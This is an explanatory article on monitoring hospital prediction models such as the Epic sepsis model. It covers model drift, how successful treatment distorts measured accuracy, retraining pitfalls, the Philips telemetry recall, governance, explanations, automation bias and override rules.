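In 2023, two county emergency departments were using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that there was an alert in 2,253 encounters with sepsis and no alert in another 3,180. Anyone relying on the alert log would therefore have missed nearly six in ten encounters with sepsis. The median warning time was zero minutes.

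Reading random records is a slow way to find missed patients. Only 2.3% of the encounters without an alert involved sepsis, so 100 random records from that group would include about two cases. The hospital should instead list everyone who died on a ward, had a cardiac arrest or moved to intensive care, remove those who had an alert in time, and choose at random from the rest. If staff choose the cases themselves, they will tend to pick the ones they remember.

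At the rate used in earlier examples, a hospital with 50 ward admissions a day has about 70 such events a month. A model with 60% sensitivity would miss about 28 of them. If one fault caused a tenth of the misses, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one example. For each patient, the reviewers should decide which of these explanations fits:

- The patient's readings were normal until the event, as they might be before a sudden blood clot in the lung.
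- The readings were abnormal, but the model gave a low score.
- Important readings were missing, late or wrong.
- The score came close to the threshold but did not reach it.
- The score reached the threshold, but the software silenced the alert or nobody received it.

Retraining the model would mainly help patients who had abnormal readings but low scores. If a blood pressure reading was late, the way nurses record observations needs to change. A near miss may be a reason to reconsider the threshold. Reviewers should also note whether staff were already worried about the patient.

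A patient with undiagnosed sepsis who recovers and goes home will not be on the list, so the hospital should add a few patients who returned within days of discharge.

### Drift

A model's performance can change even if nobody changes the model, as happened abruptly during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic sepsis model in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Between the third week before the first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

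Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients, but that explains only part of the change. Even if the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the share with an alert would have risen to just 14%, so the remaining patients must also have had higher scores than before.

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The number of alerts had risen, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure their accuracy. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with Covid-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. A hospital can quickly detect a change by counting alerts, but it needs data on patients' outcomes to find out whether the model has got worse.

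Drift can also be slow. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One system predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours, and another predicted sepsis.

| | Before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration score: AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
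| Deterioration score: calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis score: AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis score: calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The calibration slope is $b$ in this equation, which compares predicted risks with what happened:

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual risk}}{1-\text{actual risk}}=a+b\,\ln\frac{\text{predicted risk}}{1-\text{predicted risk}}$$

With perfect calibration, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. In the later period, the deterioration score had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both come from the same fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. In the first six months, the slope had already dropped to 0.88 while the AUROC had barely moved, so a hospital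 tracking only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

Calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing or late, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nurses' notes. It had little relation to changes in patients' age and other characteristics. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the outcomes needed to check a sepsis prediction took 3 to 14 days to appear in the records. These findings are a good reason to monitor inputs daily, but weaker evidence that missing data caused the drift, because each system contributed only about two years of monthly figures and the organisation was changing in other ways.

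### When successful treatment looks like a failing model

Monitoring a model gets harder once staff act on its alerts, because good care can prevent the events that would have shown the alerts to be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. The model flags 60 of them and 140 other patients, so its sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value (PPV) is 30%.

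Now staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 60 flagged events. Only 70 patients deteriorate, of whom 30 had an alert. Measured sensitivity drops to 30 of 70, or 43%, and PPV to 30 of 200, or 15%, even though the model has not changed.

If $e$ is the share of flagged events that staff prevent, the measured values are:

$$Se_{\text{measured}}=\frac{Se\,(1-e)}{1-Se\,e}\qquad \text{PPV}_{\text{measured}}=\text{PPV}\,(1-e)$$

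If staff prevented every event the model flagged, its measured sensitivity and positive predictive value would both fall to zero. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch off an alert that was helping staff prevent harm.

A model that really has got worse can produce the same percentages. The last column below shows such a model, which flags 43 of the 100 patients and 244 others in a hospital where the alerts help nobody.

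| Per 1,000 patients | Before staff act on alerts | Staff prevent half of flagged events | Model gets worse, alerts help nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 200 | 287 |
| Deteriorated after an alert | 60 | 30 | 43 |
| Deteriorated without an alert | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| Measured PPV | 30% | 15% | 15% |

The number of patients who deteriorate without an alert is more informative. It stays at 40 when staff treat flagged patients successfully, because those 40 patients had no alert for staff to act on, and it rises to 57 when the model gets worse. Hospitals should therefore track missed patients per 1,000 admissions alongside sensitivity, and compare both with the figures from silent running. However, the count will also rise if the hospital admits sicker patients or if nurses answering alerts have less time for everyone else.

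Successful treatment may also explain some of the drift in Kopanitsa's study, because ward teams were acting on the deterioration score. If they prevented events mainly among high-risk patients, the AUROC and the calibration slope would both fall, as they did. But the share of cases followed by a move to intensive care stayed close to 9%. Preventing half of the flagged events in the example would cut the total number of events by 30%, so a benefit that large is unlikely here, though a smaller one is possible.

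### The danger of retraining

Hospitals usually correct drift by retraining the model on recent records, but those records now include the effects of the alerts. In the example, 15% of flagged patients deteriorate after the alerts begin, although 30% would have done so without them. A retrained model will therefore predict a 15% risk for such patients. If the hospital sends alerts at a predicted risk of 20%, the new model will not flag them, staff will stop intervening, and the share who deteriorate will rise back to 30%. The hospital could lower the threshold to flag them again, but this would cause more false alerts for other patients.

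Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such effects in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. When a hospital already using a model for kidney injury built one to predict death, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models went live together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

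The second result matters to any hospital with several alerts. Doctors who respond to a kidney alert may also prevent deaths, so a team building a model to predict death can face the same problem because of software it has never dealt with. The size of the losses is less certain because they come from a simulation, and a real hospital's losses would depend on how often staff act on predictions and how well the treatment works.

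In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people whom predictions affect. For each patient, a hospital should store the score, the model version, whether staff saw an alert and what they did next. Without this information, nobody retraining a model can distinguish patients who were never in danger from those whom staff saved. Leaving all flagged patients out of the training data would remove most of the high-risk cases. Records from before the launch avoid the problem but become outdated, so a hospital may need to test a retrained model silently beside the old one before replacing it.

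### Predictions that cause the outcome they predict

A prediction can also harm patients and still look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model appears to work well.

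The same thing could happen with intensive-care beds. Suppose a unit used to admit 100 frail patients, of whom 50 died, and 100 stronger patients, of whom 20 died. A model correctly rates the frail patients as higher risk, and the unit decides to keep its beds for the stronger group. Without intensive care, 70 of the frail patients die instead of 50. Because of these 20 extra deaths, the AUROC of a model that only separates the two groups rises from 0.66 to 0.75.

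Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, a model's AUROC cannot fall when a hospital starts using the model to treat only the patients with the better outlook. They assume that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that the model separates patients into two groups, that treatment helps both groups, and that doctors follow the model exactly. In real hospitals, doctors already choose whom to treat and don't always follow a score. But the proof is enough to show that a steady or rising AUROC is not evidence of safety when a hospital uses a model to withhold treatment.

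They also prove that a model that stays well calibrated both before and after launch has made no difference to outcomes in this setting. Either treatment did not change, or it changed only for patients whom the change neither helped nor harmed. However, a forecast of how many beds will be free can stay calibrated and still be useful, because managers use it to schedule operations rather than to change when current patients leave.

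In the earlier preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) suggest that good care might also help explain poor results such as those of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan. Good care is unlikely to explain most of these results. If the model's true sensitivity were 60%, staff would have had to prevent about two-thirds of the flagged sepsis cases to bring the measured sensitivity down to the 33% found there. That is much larger than the effect on deaths found in any trial of these alerts.

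Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen groups of staff, because before-and-after comparisons can mislead. A hospital should have evidence from such a trial before it relies on a tool that restricts beds or treatment, because the accuracy shown in routine reports could improve even while patients' outcomes get worse.

### A fault that lasted two years

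A Philips recall shows how a monitoring service can detect dangerous events without alerting anyone. Patients using the service wear a device at home that records their heart rhythm. Software analyses the recordings and sends possible problems to cardiology technicians, who decide what to report to the patient's doctor.

From July 2022 to July 2024, some heart-monitoring events never reached a technician because a software step called "Secondary Analysis" was switched off, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists the affected events, which included atrial fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia, pauses in the heartbeat and blocks in the heart's electrical signals. Some were serious enough that the doctor should have heard about them. The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths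 related to the fault and put the recall in its most serious class.

According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts*, Philips first alerted healthcare providers in November 2024 and sent a formal correction letter on 18 December. Doctors then had to log in to a website, find their affected patients and choose whose recordings Philips should analyse again. Philips did not contact patients itself. If the new analysis found an urgent event, the doctor received it in a summary report instead of the usual urgent notification.

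Philips (2025) said in January that it had found the problem "proactively" by monitoring its products, that the service was working normally again, and that the correction affected a limited number of prescriptions. The FDA's recall record lists a quantity of about 130,000 and 41,282 customers, though some of those patients may not have had a misrouted event. The fault had lasted two years.

This was an outpatient service, and Philips did not intend it for people with life-threatening rhythms who needed monitoring in hospital. The injury figures therefore do not show how often bedside monitors or deterioration alerts fail. The way the fault stayed hidden is still relevant to those systems. Technicians could review only the events they received, and when no report arrived, doctors could not tell whether one was missing or the patient had had no problems.

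A hospital can look for the same fault by comparing how many alerts its software generates, how many reach a phone and how many somebody opens. If the software produced 60 alerts yesterday and nurses received 51, somebody should look for the other nine today. One test alert a day is not enough if different wards or kinds of alert use different routes, because a fault may affect only some routes, as it did at Philips.

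### Why incident databases miss many errors

The FDA collects reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions involving medical devices, including reports from health professionals and patients. These reports can reveal a fault that no single hospital would recognise, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. The figure of 109 injuries in the Philips case is a count of reports, so the fault may have harmed more patients, or fewer if it did not cause all of those injuries.

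Staff must suspect the software before they report it. A nurse who gets an obviously wrong alert may complain, but if a patient dies without an alert, staff are more likely to look for a missed symptom or a delayed treatment than for a software error. Patients the software misses are therefore likely to be underreported, even though they may suffer the most harm. A hospital can find them better by reviewing patients who had no alerts.

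Software that nobody treats as a regulated device is largely absent from the database. The Philips recall record lists a manufacturer, a product code and software versions. A score that a hospital built from its own records, or a model in an electronic record that the vendor does not sell as a device, may have none of these. There may also be no manufacturer to collect and investigate complaints from several hospitals. This is a large gap, since half of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 had at least one they had developed themselves (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

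Even a recorded fault may be hard to find. The FDA listed the cause of the Philips recall as "use error", although the company described it as a software configuration problem. A researcher who searched only for recalls listed under software design would miss this one. A low number of reported AI failures is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe.

Hospitals can improve their own reporting at little cost by asking on the safety-incident form whether a score or alert was involved, including one that should have appeared but didn't. They should report confirmed faults to the vendor and ask whether other customers have had the same problem.

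### How many hospitals check their models

Estimates of how often hospitals evaluate their models differ considerably. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, in which 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Chang and colleagues, using the same year's survey, reported 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

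The difference probably comes from how the researchers counted hospitals that checked only some of their models. In the analysis by Chang and colleagues, 63% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias, very close to the results of Nong and colleagues. The higher figures also include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive models | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
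|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Checked for bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

The trend is encouraging, but about four in ten hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models after launch. Very few said they did no monitoring, but 18% answered "don't know", although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. The answers are also self-reported, and a hospital that calculates one AUROC a year could answer yes, as could one that reads the records of patients its model missed every month.

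Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test predictive models locally if they had higher profit margins or built their own models. Smaller hospitals that buy a finished model have fewer people to test it but may need the test more, because the developers probably trained it on different kinds of patients. These hospitals could share an analyst with neighbouring hospitals or ask the vendor for the monthly figures in a form they can check.

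The workload is also growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that, in the 2025 survey, hospitals with any AI used it for an average of nine of the 16 purposes listed. The share of hospitals with generative AI, such as software that writes notes from recorded conversations, reached 77%, more than double the 2024 figure. The study does not cover local evaluation, so it cannot show whether monitoring has kept pace.

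### Who can switch a model off

Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive models made more than one group responsible for evaluating them. A dedicated AI committee had this responsibility at 66% of the hospitals, and department heads had it at 60%. IT staff were the least common choice, at 41%, even though they are often the only people who can find a broken data feed. Sharing the work is sensible, but every check needs one named owner, or each group may assume that another is doing it.

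A hospital committee should include a doctor, a ward nurse, an analyst and somebody from IT. Its main duties would be to:

- keep a list of every model in use, with its version, threshold, purpose and owner
- approve new models and any change to a threshold, an input or the people who receive alerts
- read the results of the regular checks, including those for different groups of patients
- investigate serious incidents and decide whether past patients need a review
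- decide when to restrict a model, switch it off or restart it.

The committee should set limits in advance, because a poor result is tempting to excuse once staff depend on a model. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* gives an example from cancer care. To stay in use, a model had to keep its AUROC within 0.10 of the validated figure and its performance in each demographic group within 20% of that in the others.

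This rule would work badly for deterioration alerts, though a clear rule is better than none. All four of Kopanitsa's systems would have passed, since the largest fall in AUROC was 0.07. In the example where staff prevented half of the flagged events, the alert's AUROC would fall from 0.72 to 0.62, almost enough to switch off a highly successful system. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, still lists which measures should trigger action as a question for future research.

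Until there is better evidence, a hospital could start with rules like these and adjust them to its own results.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Scores use the wrong patient's data, or a major input is missing for most patients | Switch off immediately |
| Test alerts do not arrive | Tell the wards, and use manual scores and phone calls until they do |
| Alerts per 100 patients double within a month | Review a sample within two days; raise the threshold or pause if staff cannot answer them all |
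| Missed patients per 1,000 admissions exceed the expected range | Look for the cause; restrict or switch off if the rise continues |
| The model misses far more patients in one group than in others | Add manual checks for that group, or stop using the score for it |
| Reviews and treatment are no faster after several months | Switch off |

The expected range has to allow for chance. A hospital where the model misses an average of 28 patients a month would see 39 or more misses in about one month in 35 even if nothing had changed. If the model's true sensitivity fell from 60% to 43%, the average would rise to about 40, but a single month would reach 39 only slightly more than half the time. A count of 39 or more is therefore a reason to investigate, but a lower count in one month is only weak evidence that sensitivity hasn't fallen. Smaller hospitals need to combine several months of counts,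 so the daily checks on data and delivery are even more important for them.

Somebody must be able to switch the alerts off at any hour without waiting for the committee. The hospital should name that person for every shift and practise the shutdown, as it would for a power failure. Staff need to know immediately that the alerts are off, because a nurse who thinks the system is still running may take the absence of alerts as a sign that the patients are fine. Wards that rely on the score should go back to a manual one, such as NEWS2, with enough nurses to take the extra observations.

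Switching off an algorithm also has risks. When Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, it stopped the correct ones along with the false ones, at a time when many patients were very ill. If the only problem is the number of alerts, a higher threshold or a daily list of high-risk patients may be safer than a complete stop. If the scores themselves are wrong, the hospital should also remove them from the screen, since doctors may keep using them if they can still see them.

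Before restarting the system, the committee should know what caused the fault and see the corrected version run silently on current patients. It should also identify anyone still in hospital, or recently discharged, who should have had an alert during the fault. This is possible only if the hospital has stored the inputs as well as the scores, so that it can calculate the correct scores.

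## What clinicians need in order to question a score

A nurse at the bedside can sometimes find an error in a score within a minute, while hospital-wide checks can take weeks. Suppose an alert goes out because a patient's record shows 36 breaths a minute. The nurse counts 16, realises somebody mistyped the number, and corrects it.

Staff can catch errors like this because they concern one patient. They may also know that a treatment explains an abnormal result, or see that a patient looks much worse than the score suggests. But they can't tell from a few patients whether a model is wrong too often. If 12% of alerts are correct, a nurse who answers 20 of them will see two or three correct ones on average. If that share halved, she would see about one, but even at 12% she has a 29% chance of seeing one or none. A nurse at Tufts would also have been unlikely to notice that Epic's sepsis model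 missed most cases in the youngest patients. Staff therefore need both details they can check at the bedside and results from checks on many patients.

### Reading a display line by line

This invented display is for a man with pneumonia. The last column gives an error that each line could expose.

| Line | What the display shows | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 64 at 14:05; alerts start at 60 | The alert is old, or the score barely crossed the threshold |
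| Trend | 35 at 06:00, 37 at 10:00, 64 at 14:05 | One wrong reading caused a sudden jump |
| Last inputs | Breathing rate at 13:55; lactate at 16:20 yesterday | The score depends on an outdated result |
| Missing values | Bilirubin never measured; average value used | The model treats an unknown result as ordinary |
| Contributing factors | Breathing rate of 36, then oxygen, then age | Somebody mistyped a reading, or it has a harmless cause |
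| Local PPV | 14 in 100 alerts here came before a death or move to intensive care within 24 hours | Staff think an alert means that collapse is likely |
| Blind spots | Does not use nurses' notes; misses more cases in patients under 35 | Staff take a low score as proof that a patient is safe |

The trend helps staff distinguish a new problem from a permanent one. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. One doctor considered the trend the most important part of the data, because a fast pulse is normal for some patients and a new danger sign in others. But a flat trend can also mean that nobody has taken new readings, so the display should show beside the trend when each input was recorded.

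Missing values are easy to overlook because the software fills them in. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, built a model that carries forward the last known result, as eCART does, and uses the average from its training patients if there is no earlier result. The model also receives a marker showing that the result is missing. A nurse needs the same information, because without it a very sick patient whose blood nobody has tested could seem to have ordinary results.

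The local PPV is harder to present. The Brisbane doctors preferred probabilities to points, while the nurses cared more about what to do at each score. A display could give both, such as "14 in 100" followed by "examine within 30 minutes". The figure has to come from the hospital's own alerts, and it describes all alerts at that level rather than this patient's exact risk. A low figure could lead staff to ignore alerts, so they should know why the hospital considers 14 in 100 worth a visit.

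The way a score is labelled also affects how clinicians interpret it. *Principles for Real-World Implementation of Bedside Predictive Analytics Monitoring* describes CoMET, a display that shows each patient as a comet that gets larger and darker as the risk rises. At first, its axes showed the risk of specific events, such as needing a breathing tube. Clinicians were confused when a high-risk patient had trouble breathing but never needed the tube, so the team relabelled the axes as measures of instability. Staff welcomed the change, but a broader label makes it harder to tell when the score is wrong.

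Staff also asked what to do when a score rose. At the academic hospital using CoMET, ward nurses tell a junior doctor when a score unexpectedly rises by two units on the tool's five-point scale, and the doctor examines the patient. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, considers a tool unready for use if nobody can explain what should change when its output appears.

### Do explanations help staff catch mistakes?

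Doctors generally want to know which factors raised a score. In *Leveraging AI-based prediction in perioperative and critical care*, van der Meijden (2025) reports a survey of 64 doctors in two Dutch intensive-care units about the discharge tool Pacmed Critical. When asked whether it was important to them to have insight into the contributing factors, their median answer was "agree". But doctors can like an explanation and still be unable to use it to spot an error.

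*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases alone and six with predictions from an AI model. In three of those six, the predictions came from a systematically biased version of the model. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

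Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives these results.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some explanations showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but even this obvious clue did not restore the participants' accuracy.

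The trial leaves open the possibility that explanations help. The confidence interval for their effect on accuracy with the biased model ran from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, so they might have undone more than half of the harm. Participants also had no patient to examine and were making diagnoses rather than answering alerts. A nurse can check an alert that lists "breathing rate 36" by counting the breaths, while a doctor has no such simple check for a highlighted patch on an X-ray.

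Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer. They recommend thorough validation instead, and warn against requiring explanations for every clinical model. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* likewise objects to explanations that a second method produces after the model has made its prediction. Such a method only approximates the model, so its explanations may include factors the model did not use.

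Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe faults that researchers found by examining what models relied on. A model for predicting deaths in intensive care relied partly on visits from a priest. Models for detecting Covid-19 on X-rays used marks such as the letter "R" beside the patient's right side. Both faults could have gone unnoticed, with accuracy figures remaining good, until a hospital changed its visiting rules or its X-ray labels.

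These examples contradict Ghassemi and colleagues less than they seem to, because researchers found the faults by studying how the models worked, not by reading a single explanation while caring for a patient. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends a similar approach, comparing the main factors behind a model's correct predictions with those behind its incorrect ones. A hospital analyst could do this every few months.

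Another argument for explanations is that doctors can't take responsibility for decisions they don't understand. Abgrall and colleagues answer that doctors already use paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. But doctors trust paracetamol because of long experience and clinical trials, so the comparison supports testing models more than it supports accepting unexplained ones. Melissa McCradden and the lawyer Ian Stedman emphasise that doctors must be able to defend their decisions legally. But they consider it problematic at present to require an explanation for each prediction, according to the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024).

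Abgrall and colleagues suggest the Hypotension Prediction Index as an example of a tool whose speed and efficiency may matter more than an explanation. The example is awkward because critics found a flaw in the index's original validation by examining how the developers had selected their data. An explanation of each patient's score might never have revealed that flaw.

Newer work has not produced strong evidence that explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, and that further gain could be due to chance. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found 64 studies of sepsis models that reported some form of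 explanation. Few showed how the explanation would change what clinicians did.

Doctors can sometimes improve on poor advice without a detailed explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 US critical-care doctors made six difficult treatment decisions with advice from an imperfect AI system. Those who got simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. This doesn't show that the advice helped, because the comparison doesn't include how doctors would have done without it. Doctors who got a less prescriptive kind of advice did worse, at 42.9%. The researchers think that a clear recommendation, even a weak one, prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment.

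A hospital should therefore show staff contributing factors they can check, but it shouldn't rely on those factors to protect against a biased model. Validation can find that bias, but it can't detect that someone has just mistyped a patient's breathing rate.

### Automation bias and dismissed alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Deciding with the machine*, a nursing commentary, distinguishes between following bad advice and failing to act because the system gave no alert. It also describes the opposite problem, where a nurse has seen so many false sepsis alerts that she dismisses the next one by reflex.

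The trial by Jabbour and colleagues measured the first kind of error in hospital care and found that accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in an experiment where 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Reading mammograms is very different from working on a ward, where staff can examine the patient and usually know that most alerts are false.

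The greater danger with deterioration scores may be that staff fail to act when the system gives no alert. Several nurses interviewed in Brisbane had seen colleagues suspect that a patient was getting worse but not call for help, because the score was below the threshold. The interviews can't show how often this happens. A hospital could find out in its monthly review of missed patients by counting those for whom someone had recorded a concern hours earlier but not called for help.

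*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of 362 sepsis alerts in which 30% of nurses, but only 9% of doctors and other providers, said that an alert had changed a patient's care. Verma and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed TREWS sepsis alerts within three hours in 38% of cases. Neither figure measures how often staff dismiss correct alerts, because some alerts will have been false and others will have concerned patients whom staff were already treating. To measure wrongful dismissal, a hospital should start with alerts that were followed by an event, remove those about patients already receiving suitable care, and count how many of the rest got no timely review.

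Reducing false alerts may lead staff to rely too much on the alerts that remain. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study of junior doctors in Australia, suggests that staff might automatically accept AI alerts if those alerts were usually right. The doctors used only rule-based alerts, so this is a prediction rather than a finding. Even so, a hospital that raises its alert threshold to reduce false alerts should check that staff still examine patients as carefully.

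One possible safeguard is for staff to form their own opinion before seeing the model's output. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this, along with training exercises that include deliberately wrong AI output. One of the Brisbane clinicians, a nurse educator, had seen colleagues become so convinced by a sepsis warning that they overlooked an unrelated illness. An alert could prompt the nurse to examine the patient before it displays the suspected diagnosis, provided this doesn't delay urgent treatment.

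### When staff and the model disagree

Verma and colleagues compared their model with clinicians' own predictions at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto. On weekdays from April to August 2019, a research assistant asked nurses and doctors which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during that hospital stay. The researchers collected 3,374 answers about 960 stays. The hospital had no early warning system at the time, so software did not influence the answers.

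The model had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for clinicians and 0.60 for NEWS. This comparison put clinicians at a disadvantage because they had answered only yes or no, which limits how finely they could rank patients. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, the model scored 0.32 and clinicians 0.33. The model was better at predicting moves to intensive care, while doctors were better at predicting deaths.

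The results are most useful when grouped by who thought the patient was at high risk. The last column is calculated from the study's percentages.

| Who predicted high risk | Hospital stays | Died or went to intensive care | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 60% | 7 |
| Model only | 23 | 35% | 8 |
| Clinician only | 54 | 27% | 14 |
| Neither | 872 | 4% | 32 |

About one in three patients who triggered an alert but didn't worry their nurse died or went to intensive care, so a nurse would be wrong to dismiss every such alert. A doctor who dismissed a nurse's worry because of a low score would be making a similar mistake. Clinicians alone identified about a third of the patients who deteriorated, and the model alone about a quarter. Together they identified about half, with two false alarms for each correct prediction.

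These numbers are small and come from one hospital. Four of the researchers had also helped invent a similar warning system that a start-up acquired. A larger uncertainty is what would happen if staff saw the model's predictions. Combining those predictions with clinicians' own judgments worked because the model and the clinicians made different mistakes. If clinicians copied the model, they would repeat more of its mistakes and the benefit would shrink. This is another reason for staff to record their own concern before they look at the score.

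### Mandatory responses

Many of the complaints in Brisbane were about what staff had to do after an alert. Both hospitals used Q-ADDS, a points-based score calculated from vital signs. After an alert, a nurse had to examine the patient and, depending on the score, notify a doctor. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts in 2019, or roughly 410 a day.

One junior doctor described a patient whose systolic blood pressure was normally 95 and who had no symptoms. When it dropped to 89, just below the limit of 90, the nurse had to contact the doctor in the middle of the night. Patients with stable heart failure could trigger several reviews in a row for the same low blood pressure. One doctor and two nurses said that nurses had too little freedom to decide how to respond. Sometimes the patient just needed to sit up or have an oxygen mask refitted, but experienced nurses complained that their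 colleagues were learning to follow a fixed protocol instead of asking why a reading had changed.

Unnecessary responses to alerts can also harm patients. High blood pressure is expected for a day or two after some strokes, and repeated alerts could lead staff to lower it too quickly.

There are good arguments for mandatory responses, however. Three other doctors warned against loosening the criteria for emergency calls just because a patient's score was repetitive, since these patients were still at risk. Junior staff also valued having a score to support them when they called a senior colleague. If responses were optional, a new nurse might be reluctant to wake a doctor, and a busy doctor might tell her to wait. Blythe and colleagues interviewed too few people to show how common either problem is, but a hospital could keep a rule while allowing some flexibility.

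Doctors could, for example, change one limit for one patient and set a time for the change to expire. For the patient with a normal blood pressure of 95, the new limit might be 85 for the next 24 hours. Another junior doctor in Brisbane wanted the software to recalculate the score after such a change, and it should, so staff can see whether the other readings are still worrying. A fast pulse and a falling blood pressure might mean the patient is bleeding, even if the pressure is above the new limit.

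### A workable override

Abgrall and colleagues list feedback channels and harm reporting among the things clinicians should know about an AI model, but they don't set out a procedure for either. A hospital could try these rules on one ward first and adjust them before using them elsewhere.

| Situation | Who may decide | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| The patient looks worse than the score suggests | Any member of staff may call the response team, without permission | The concern, after making the call |
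| A moderate alert seems wrong | The patient's nurse, after an examination | The reason, new readings and time of the next check, within an hour |
| An emergency alert seems wrong | A doctor or rapid response nurse who has examined the patient | The reason, new readings and plan |
| An expected abnormality keeps causing alerts | The doctor responsible for the patient | The new limit, the reason and when it expires |

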